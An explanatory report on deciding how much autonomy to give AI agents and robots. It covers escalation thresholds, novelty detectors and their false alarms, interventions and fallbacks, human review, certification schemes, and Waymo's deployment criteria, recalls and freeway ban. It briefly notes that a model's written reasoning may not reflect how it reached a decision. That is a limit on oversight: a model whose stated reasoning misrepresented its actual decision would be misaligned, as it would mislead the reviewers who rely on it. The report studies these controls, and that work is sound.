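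Language models differ widely in the threshold they apply when deciding whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose between the two. Each model was told how accurate a simple rule was in such cases. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once that accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, needed about 91%.

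Stating the penalties helped some models. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected penalty in 64.7% of cases at first, in 75.8% when told that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times that for escalating, and in 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A small model that the researchers trained to write out the expected-penalty calculation was right almost every time, but its score fell to about 84% when they withheld the accuracy figure. A model can therefore learn the arithmetic easily, but an operator in a new environment doesn't know what accuracy to put into it.

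### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases, of which 10 are novel. A detector that catches 95% of novel cases will raise about 9.5 true alarms. The best detector in the lunar-lander tests flagged an average of 37.8% of familiar cases. At that rate, there will also be about 374 false alarms, and only 2.5% of all alarms will be correct. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about half will be correct.

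| Novel cases in 1,000 | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.8% | 9.5 | 374 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 37.8% | 95 | 340 | 22% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9 | 91% |

In this illustrative example, the shares of novel cases are invented, and the lunar-lander figure applies to steps of a simulated flight. The rows with a 1% rate describe a better detector, because raising the same detector's threshold to reach that rate would make it miss more novel cases.

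With the figures above, the worst detector in the table about breaks even. Its 9.5 true alarms save 741 minutes, and its 374 false ones waste 748. This assumes that the agent would have failed in every novel case. If half of the novel cases are harmless, the alarms waste about twice as much time as they save.

False alarms also delay a robot's return to autonomy. Suppose a robot regains control only after 20 frames in a row are classified as familiar, and false alarms occur independently. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this takes about 22 frames on average. At 37.8%, it takes about 35,000 frames, or nearly an hour at ten frames a second.

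### Interventions that interrupt successful work

A correct alarm has no value if the intervention can't rescue the task, and a false one may ruin a task that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) express the effect on an agent's success rate as

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *p* is the failure rate without intervention, *r* is the share of failures that intervention rescues and *d* is the share of successes that it disrupts. Intervention therefore helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

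One study trained a small model to predict failures and had it either undo the agent's last action or send a warning. The model predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but undoing actions cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to 38%. On simulated household tasks, warnings raised another agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 pilot tasks with and without intervention before enabling it. In their household pilot, intervention turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures, so it would help overall only if the failure rate without it was above 82%. That rate was about 89%, and intervention did help. The 56% estimate was rough, though, because the agent succeeded in only about five of every 50 pilot tasks.

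Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if each alarm stops it and restarts the task. They tested two robot-control models in simulation. The break-even false-alarm rate is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *ds*/*k*,

where *p* is the failure rate, *d* is now the share of failures detected, *s* is the saving from stopping a failure early and *k* is the cost of a false alarm, including the repeated attempt. They measured costs in resets and valued a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a reset.

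One model failed in 13.7% of attempts. A monitor that checked for lack of progress detected 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Each detected failure saved about 0.09 resets, while each false alarm added about 1.24. At those rates, the monitor would have saved resets overall only if it raised false alarms in less than 1.0% of successful attempts. It raised them in 7.25%, so it added more resets than it saved. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have to keep false alarms below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, depending on the model and on when the false alarms came.

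These limits are strict because every failure in the simulation was a timeout that damaged nothing. If each failure had also caused damage worth one reset, and every alarm had come in time to prevent it, the same formula would allow a false-alarm rate of about 11%, and the monitor would have been worth using. An operator should therefore calculate the limit from the harm its own agent can do.

A failure score also can't show whether help would work. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, restarted simulated household tasks from the same point and compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was high, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. They then trained a controller on these results. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, the controller handed over in 35% of episodes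 and 45% succeeded. A gate based on predicted failure handed over in 48%, and 37% succeeded.

### A robot arm that stops when it detects novelty

Haider and colleagues studied how a gate affects safety, using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. After training, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 familiar episodes. The researchers then made five changes and ran 100 episodes with each. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

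The fallback was to stop moving the arm. For each dangerous episode, they worked backwards from the fall to find the last step at which stopping would have prevented it. A detector got credit only if it raised its alarm by that step. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of steps in familiar episodes.

The table shows the results for PEDM, the dynamics model from the earlier tests, which did best of three detectors. The last two columns show the published rates converted into counts.

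| Change | Successful episodes | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by stopping | Dangerous episodes flagged in time | Other episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Ball instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
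| Box that keeps moving | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

Over all five changes, stopping the arm at PEDM's alarm could have prevented 122 of 198 dangerous episodes, but not the other 76. It would also have stopped the arm unnecessarily in 227 of the 302 episodes without a dangerous fall. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.90, but this standard score only measures how well a detector distinguishes changed episodes from familiar ones. It doesn't measure how many dangerous episodes stopping would prevent or how many stops would be unnecessary.

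Haider and colleagues didn't report how many tasks the arm would complete with the gate on, but their figures give an upper bound. When the box started near the edge, PEDM flagged 46 episodes that weren't dangerous. Only 11 of the 100 episodes failed, so at least 35 of the 46 would have succeeded. The operator would therefore give up at least 35 of 89 successful moves to prevent nine falls. With the large box, the arm rarely succeeded anyway, so stopping it would lose few successful moves.

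Even in a familiar setting, the gate would interrupt a lot of work. If an episode has 50 steps and false alarms are independent, a detector that flags 1% of steps will stop about 40% of ordinary episodes. An engineer could reduce these interruptions by requiring several alarms in a row, but the arm would then take longer to stop when the setting really is new.

False alarms do much less harm when the fallback can do the agent's job. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied a video streaming agent that did better than simple rules on familiar networks and worse on unfamiliar ones. Their preliminary results suggest that switching to a simple rule when the agent is uncertain keeps much of its advantage on familiar networks and avoids the losses on unfamiliar ones. After a false alarm, the video keeps playing, though the picture may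 be slightly worse.

### A game halted by its background colour

Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, built a gate for an agent that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. They trained a neural network to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights, using only game states from the agent's training. The copying error is small on familiar states and tends to be larger on new ones, so it serves as a novelty score.

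Individual scores were noisy, so Selby and Staley smoothed them over each game and compared the result with the averages of 250 familiar games. The gate switches the agent off when fewer than 0.5% of familiar games would have an average that far from normal, or about 2.8 standard deviations. In one example, they changed the background from black to a very dark grey, and the gate would have halted the agent after about 50 steps.

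This shows that a novelty score can trigger a halt, but not that halting helped. Selby and Staley changed only the background, and they didn't measure whether the agent played worse against the grey background or how many games it would have completed with the gate on. In a poster on the same work, they define unfamiliar states as unsafe, so even halting a capable agent counts as a success.

The detector may also do worse on other changes. An early version barely distinguished dark grey from black, so Selby and Staley adjusted it until it separated the two well. They acknowledge that an engineer can't tune a detector to a change nobody has predicted. Checking the score at every step also gives the gate many chances to halt a familiar game by mistake, so the real rate of false halts may be higher than 0.5%.

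### A proposal for human review of novel inputs

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes giving the decision to a human operator. A detector monitors each stream of inputs. When it flags an input, a second layer shows how the agent is handling it, for example by displaying the agent's written reasoning. The operator then interrupts the agent, lets it proceed or starts a fallback.

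In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. The detector flags a pressure reading unlike any in the training data. The operator sees from the agent's reasoning that it has recognised a possible early sign of a leak and taken a cautious action, so the operator lets it continue. A gate based only on novelty might have switched off the agent even though it was responding well.

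Flehmig and colleagues derived the framework from a review of earlier work and say that it still lacks extensive empirical validation. Their hydrogen case is imagined. They also say that the framework suits only decisions that leave time for human analysis, so it could help with a suspicious refund but not with a skidding robot. Its parts have a mixed record when used individually. An engineer using it would still have to choose a threshold, a fallback and what the agent may do while it waits for the operator.

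The second layer is less certain. Flehmig and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Even when it does, it can mislead a reviewer if the agent has misjudged its surroundings, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the cybersecurity test. An operator should therefore also see the raw input and check the facts independently.

### A proposal for certificates before deployment

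*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a pre-deployment gate. Each agent gets an "operational envelope" that states its permitted actions, its subject areas, the rules it must follow and which of four autonomy levels it has. At the first level, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, a person approves its plans. At the third, it acts within limits and escalates when unsure, and at the fourth, it works alone and reports afterwards.

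Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, and a language model grades the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios may be deployed. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one that scores lower may not be deployed. Agents with more autonomy are tested on more scenarios and must pass a higher percentage of them.

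A pass is stronger evidence when it covers more scenarios. An agent that behaves correctly in 90% of cases has an 18% chance of reaching a 95% pass mark in 30 independent scenarios, but less than a 1% chance in 300. A higher pass mark for higher autonomy makes sense too, because nobody will catch the remaining mistakes. However, Tuan and Sanyal present this requirement as a design choice and don't test whether it reduces failures. They call the 95% and 80% marks illustrative, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%.

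They did test scenario generation, comparing four methods in banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, using 125 legal requirements and 1,800 scenarios.

| How the scenarios were generated | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| From a set of imagined users | 33% | 53% |
| From extracts of the industry description | 45% | 57% |
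| From the full structured description | 48% | 40% |

The structured description covered significantly more requirements than imagined users did, and this result held for two other language models. Its advantage over the other two methods could be due to chance. Its 48% coverage is far below the 95% that the scheme requires for a certificate. There were only 25 planted faults, so the differences in the last column are weak evidence, but they give no sign that methods with better legal coverage find more faults. The paper discloses that Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. Tuan also designed the industry descriptions and the checklist of requirements.

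The certificate applies to one version of the agent's code, one model and one version of the industry description, and a change to any of them invalidates it. A redesigned booking website changes none of the three, so the scheme wouldn't detect the kind of novelty that matters most for the travel-booking agent unless someone updated the industry description. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, by contrast, can lapse when the operational environment changes.

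### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

Many new things are harmless, so a gate that halts the robot because the walls are green wastes time. Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is overly sensitive and can't tell whether a situation is a threat. Engineers can reduce unnecessary halts by measuring something closer to the task, such as stopping distance. Once a trial has shown that the agent copes with a change, they can also add examples of it to the data that counts as familiar.

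The opposite problem is more serious, because a novelty gate offers no protection when a task is familiar but dangerous, like the robot's evening rush. The gate must also depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines how critical a moment is by the reward an agent would lose if it acted at random for the next few steps. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts a software agent's actions into execute, ask or refuse, and an operator can adjust the balance with one threshold. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists irreversible operations, sensitive data and low confidence as reasons to halt and ask a person.

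The cost rule combines severity with novelty. Suppose asking an employee always takes two minutes.

| Booking agent's action | Cost of a mistake | Ask if the probability of a mistake exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat that expires by itself | 4 minutes | 50% |
| Book a ticket with free cancellation | 20 minutes | 10% |
| Book a non-refundable ticket | 1,000 minutes | 0.2% |

If the agent makes mistakes 1% of the time on a familiar website, it should ask for approval only before buying non-refundable tickets, because a mistake there loses money. If a redesign raises that rate to 15%, it should ask before any booking but can still hold seats on its own, because holding seats is harmless.

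Novelty can also make the severity estimate wrong. If the button that used to hold a seat now charges the customer's card, the gate will treat the charge as a low-severity action. A limit outside the website, such as a payment card that needs approval for each charge, still works because it doesn't depend on what the page appears to do.

### Alarms that come too late

In the robot-arm tests, the arm had to stop an average of 10 to 20 steps before the box would have fallen to prevent the fall, depending on the change. Some changes became apparent only after the arm had touched the box. With the heavy box, all 30 falls were preventable, but PEDM gave enough warning for only 13.

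One remedy is to predict whether recovery is still possible. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes such a monitor for a walking robot. It raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes and predicted every fall. Under the hardest pushes, it gave an average of 0.58 seconds' warning before the robot's torso hit the ground, and switching to a balancing program reduced falls. A monitor like this must learn from recoveries and falls, and that experience is easier to get for pushes than for changes nobody has anticipated.

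An operator can also avoid depending on early alarms by starting the agent at a low autonomy level at every new site. A robot that starts at walking pace will still reveal the slippery floor when it brakes, but it will slide only a short way. The operator can then raise its autonomy level as it completes checked deliveries. This approach slows the robot somewhat at sites that turn out to be ordinary.

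### Reviewers who approve by habit

False alarms can lead operators to ignore true ones, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. In the base-rate example, a reviewer who let the agent continue after every alarm without looking would be right 97.5% of the time, but the gate would then add delay and offer hardly any protection.

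Flehmig and colleagues suggest that operators should interact with the system regularly during normal work, not only in emergencies. An operator could also add known mistakes to the queue and measure how many the reviewer catches. But the number of alarms matters most. If a reviewer can properly examine 20 cases a day, the engineer should set the threshold to flag about that many, and restrict the agent's permissions to limit the harm from cases that fall below it.

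### When stopping is unsafe

Haider and colleagues point out that a gate is useless without a fallback that keeps the system safe. When the box kept moving, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 dangerous episodes, however early the alarm came. Software agents have the same problem. If the booking agent stops after charging the card but before confirming the seat, the customer has paid but has no confirmed seat.

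A better fallback can help, but it needs its own tests. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a short recovery routine in which the robot paused, usually released the object and pulled back before trying again. For one robot, the routine raised the number of failures that at some point had at least an even chance of rescue from 14 to 33 out of 66. In another test, with noise added to the robot's movements, the routine lowered that number from 51 to 41 out of 87.

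*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes systems that use general-purpose AI models to choose or create a fallback for each situation. One of them rejects plans that are close to known failures, but this doesn't address unknown failures, which are a particular concern in a new environment. If no tested fallback exists for a task, the operator has to limit the agent beforehand, for example by letting it prepare a booking but not pay.

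The fallback can fail for the same reason as the agent. *Physical AI* warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can disable both the check on an action and the fallback, and calls for testing the safeguards together as well as separately. If a warehouse robot's detector and emergency brake rely on the same wheel sensor, a fault in that sensor could hide a skid from the detector and make the brake respond wrongly.

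## How deployed systems are given more autonomy

Organisations mostly give a system more autonomy after it has performed well under supervision, and take some away after something goes wrong. Waymo's driverless taxis are a well-documented case. The company has published how it approves deployments, regulators keep records of failures, and the cars have driven far enough for a comparison with human drivers. The published procedure does not score how new an environment is, although parts of it address similar questions.

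### Waymo's readiness criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, applies before a deployment. Each review covers a particular context: the vehicle with its hardware and software, the operational design domain (ODD), the places where the cars will work, and the size of the deployment. Moving to a new city therefore changes the context even if the software stays the same. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* calls for the same analysis for new areas, safety-relevant software updates and new vehicle models.

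Engineers assess predicted collision risk by estimating how many crashes the cars will have per million miles at each level of severity. The estimate combines real collisions with simulations of what could have happened in other events, including near misses. Engineers compare it with human drivers' crash rates, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Reviewers also consider how certain the difference from human drivers is and whether the new release does better than earlier ones.

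Engineers need simulations because injury crashes are rare. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Phoenix have 2.03 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, its cars would have to drive about 1.5 million miles there without an injury crash to show that their rate is lower. Near misses are more common, so engineers can learn from much less driving, but only if the simulator correctly predicts which near misses would have become crashes.

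Another criterion concerns scenarios with a high potential for injury. Reviewers check how many of the reasonably foreseeable ones the tests cover and how well the car performs in them. They also judge how many remain unknown, for example from how often engineers discover new ones. Of the twelve criteria, this one comes closest to measuring novelty. But a discovery rate from existing cities, like the Good–Turing estimate, can't show how many unlisted scenarios a new city contains.

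Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets a release must meet. For example, engineers prioritize high-injury scenarios above a certain frequency, but the paper gives that frequency only as "X%". They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other publications for how Waymo sets some of its targets. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo measures, but not how narrowly a particular release passed.

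### Who approves a release

Each assessment method has an owner at Waymo, who reports on the release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The owners, committee members and board members all work for Waymo. The board approves the targets before the review begins, which makes it harder to adjust a target to fit a result. It weighs the criteria by judgement because Favarò and colleagues think no one can yet combine all the risks into a single number.

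The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can leave out difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A mileage limit reduces the harm from an overoptimistic prediction. If the injury-crash rate in a new city could be up to 2 per million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles holds the expected number of such crashes to at most 0.2.

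Dividing the mileage requires judgement about how cities differ. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that share an ODD but get different amounts of rain, so uncertainty about the weather affects the risk differently in each. A measure of distance or scenario coverage could inform this judgement, but the paper doesn't give a formula for it.

### Entering a new city

Waymo's procedure for new cities relies on how well its cars drive there. Waymo described the steps in *Safe, Routine, Ready*, its announcement of driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Engineers compare the cars' performance with a proven baseline, identify unusual local characteristics and refine the software if necessary. Paoletto (2026) adds in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that expansion includes closed-course trials and phased testing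 on public roads.

This is close to the labelled trial described earlier. Whether a city passes depends on how well the cars drive there, regardless of how unusual its architecture is or how closely it resembles Phoenix. The comparison covers only what happens during the trial, so a later road closure or flood can still cause trouble.

Waymo reports that each new city requires fewer local refinements. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) described cars in 15 US cities that kept encountering unexpected situations they had no set response for. Both accounts can be true. If the number of new situations per million miles halves while the fleet's mileage triples, the cars will encounter 50% more of them in total.

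### Permits and miles in California

California also requires companies to earn autonomy in stages. They must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy their vehicles. Rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, and six have received one to test without a driver. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

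These minimums can expose a poor system, but they are too low to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the injury-crash rate is below about 60 per million miles, roughly 30 times the human rate in Phoenix. The state therefore also has to rely on other evidence.

On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo, adding more of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the company could previously operate on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles.

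Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to the state commission that regulates its passenger service, shows that the other conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) stayed the same. They include all road types, speed limits and hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather excluded is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments" but commits to validating it in each new area before operating there without a driver. It can also restrict the cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather.

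An operational design domain this broad can't measure how new an environment is. It includes freeways and heavy rain and doesn't exclude closed lanes or floods, so a car can meet something it handles badly while still within its approved conditions.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed for construction. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the later ones.

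| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, recalled 3,871 cars |
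| 5 November | Three entered a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco | The DMV banned driverless freeway operation from 11 November |
| 6 November | One tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway | The DMV cited this incident in the same ban |

Waymo carried out the June recall with a software update that improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave these zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. The update also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This slowdown is a simple autonomy gate, but it responds to one danger that engineers had already seen and wouldn't necessarily respond to other unfamiliar situations.

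Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its corrections work.

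Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the filing on closed lanes listed 11 entries and no final fix.

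A novelty score for whole cities would probably not have prevented these incidents, because closed lanes are a small part of a freeway network and barely affect an average over all of it. A detector that checked each scene might have flagged the cones as unusual. But Waymo said that in the May entries the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car could have recognised the zone and still driven into it.

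The incidents also show why fleet mileage can overstate experience. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, probably because several cars with the same software encountered the same closures. Ten cars correctly passing the same closure provide much less evidence than one car correctly passing ten different closures. An engineer applying the 3/*n* rule should therefore count distinct closures rather than cars or miles.

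### The overall crash record

These failures are a small part of an otherwise very good record. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

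Waymo's record is weaker evidence about new environments. It covers five of the 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo operates, so it leaves out most of the newer cities. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they don't show how its cars compare with people on freeways.

Even a complete average could hide a serious hazard that rarely arises. The DMV banned freeway operation without waiting for a worker to be hurt, because cars kept entering zones where people were working, which it called an "imminent hazard". An operator likewise has reason to restrict a robot that drives into a closed aisle, even if its overall accident rate is low.

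### A software update and a flooded road

Experience with one version of a system may not apply to the next. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so it wrongly classed some stopped cars as being in the way and moved them on.

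The buses and streets were the same as before, so measuring the environment would have shown nothing new. Waymo's policy of reviewing safety-relevant updates addresses the right risk, but this fault still reached cars on the road. Waymo learned of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining a year later whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the installation was finished.

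NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that in April 2026 an empty self-driving car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. Because the car had already detected the hazard, a better novelty score would not have helped without a rule that made it stop.

Waymo responded the same day, before it had a final software fix. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions don't require a car to judge the depth of water. They probably also cancel some trips on roads that would have stayed dry, but Waymo could introduce them after a single incident.

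### New prescriptions in Utah

A medical trial in Utah counts patients instead of miles to decide when to reduce supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot began on 5 October. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications in the state, but for renewals a clinician has chosen the drug beforehand.

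| Patients | What the physician does | Upper limit on the error rate if the physician finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the 3/*n* rule and assumes that the physician recognises every error. After the 100th patient, the physician changes from an approver to something like an observer, in Feng and colleagues' terms for levels of autonomy. An error rate just under 3% is still plausible at that point. The pilot also limits the possible harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

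The number of patients seen so far doesn't show whether the next one resembles them. Suppose the first 500 are mostly teenagers with ordinary acne, and the next is a 50-year-old with rosacea, a skin condition that can look like acne. If the physician checks 20 of the week's 200 cases at random, this one has a 90% chance of going unchecked. A novelty detector could send it to the physician immediately, if the detector responds to the features that distinguish rosacea from acne.

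### Monitoring the design domain of an aircraft system

European aviation guidance calls for a measurement related to novelty. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It asks developers to build systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), checking both the range of the inputs and their distribution.

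Suppose a camera system that helps pilots land was designed for visibility between 2 and 10 km. A simple comparison can detect that a landing in 1 km visibility is outside this range. A low sun and a wet runway may each be within their permitted ranges but hardly ever have appeared together in the training data. Detecting that combination requires a check against the distribution of the training data, which is much more likely than a range check to raise false alarms or miss something important.

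It is easier to monitor whether a system is still within its operational design domain (ODD) when the ODD has measurable limits. For example, if an ODD permits up to 20 mm of rain an hour, a rain gauge can trigger an alarm when rainfall exceeds that limit, which would be impossible if the ODD permitted all rain.

### Local experience and measured novelty

Waymo's mileage limits and Utah's patient counts rely mainly on experience with the agent in use. Their main advantage is that they measure results directly, so a trial can reveal a familiar danger, such as the evening rush, and won't restrict a robot because of an unfamiliar but harmless feature, such as green walls.

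Experience accumulates slowly, however, and people are exposed to risk in the meantime. Six cars had entered construction zones in Phoenix before seven more did so in the Bay Area. A detector could in principle have acted on the first unusual scene, without waiting for a bad outcome, but the detectors described earlier raise many false alarms, and an unnecessary stop on a freeway can be dangerous.

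Operators might also base the length of a local trial on how new the city is, running shorter trials in cities that resemble familiar ones. This would be risky for now, because Jang's city-similarity measure predicted Waymo's crashes no better than a model that ignored which cities were alike.

A safer use is to direct the trial towards unfamiliar cases. In the earlier warehouse example, about 7% of scenarios at the new site were of types absent from the robot's training data. To show that the robot fails in fewer than 5% of those scenarios, the engineer needs to test it on 60 of them without a failure. The robot would need about 860 randomly chosen deliveries to encounter 60 unfamiliar scenarios, but only 60 deliveries if the engineer can arrange them deliberately. The engineer still needs a separate random trial to estimate the overall failure rate and to find failures in situations that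 looked familiar.
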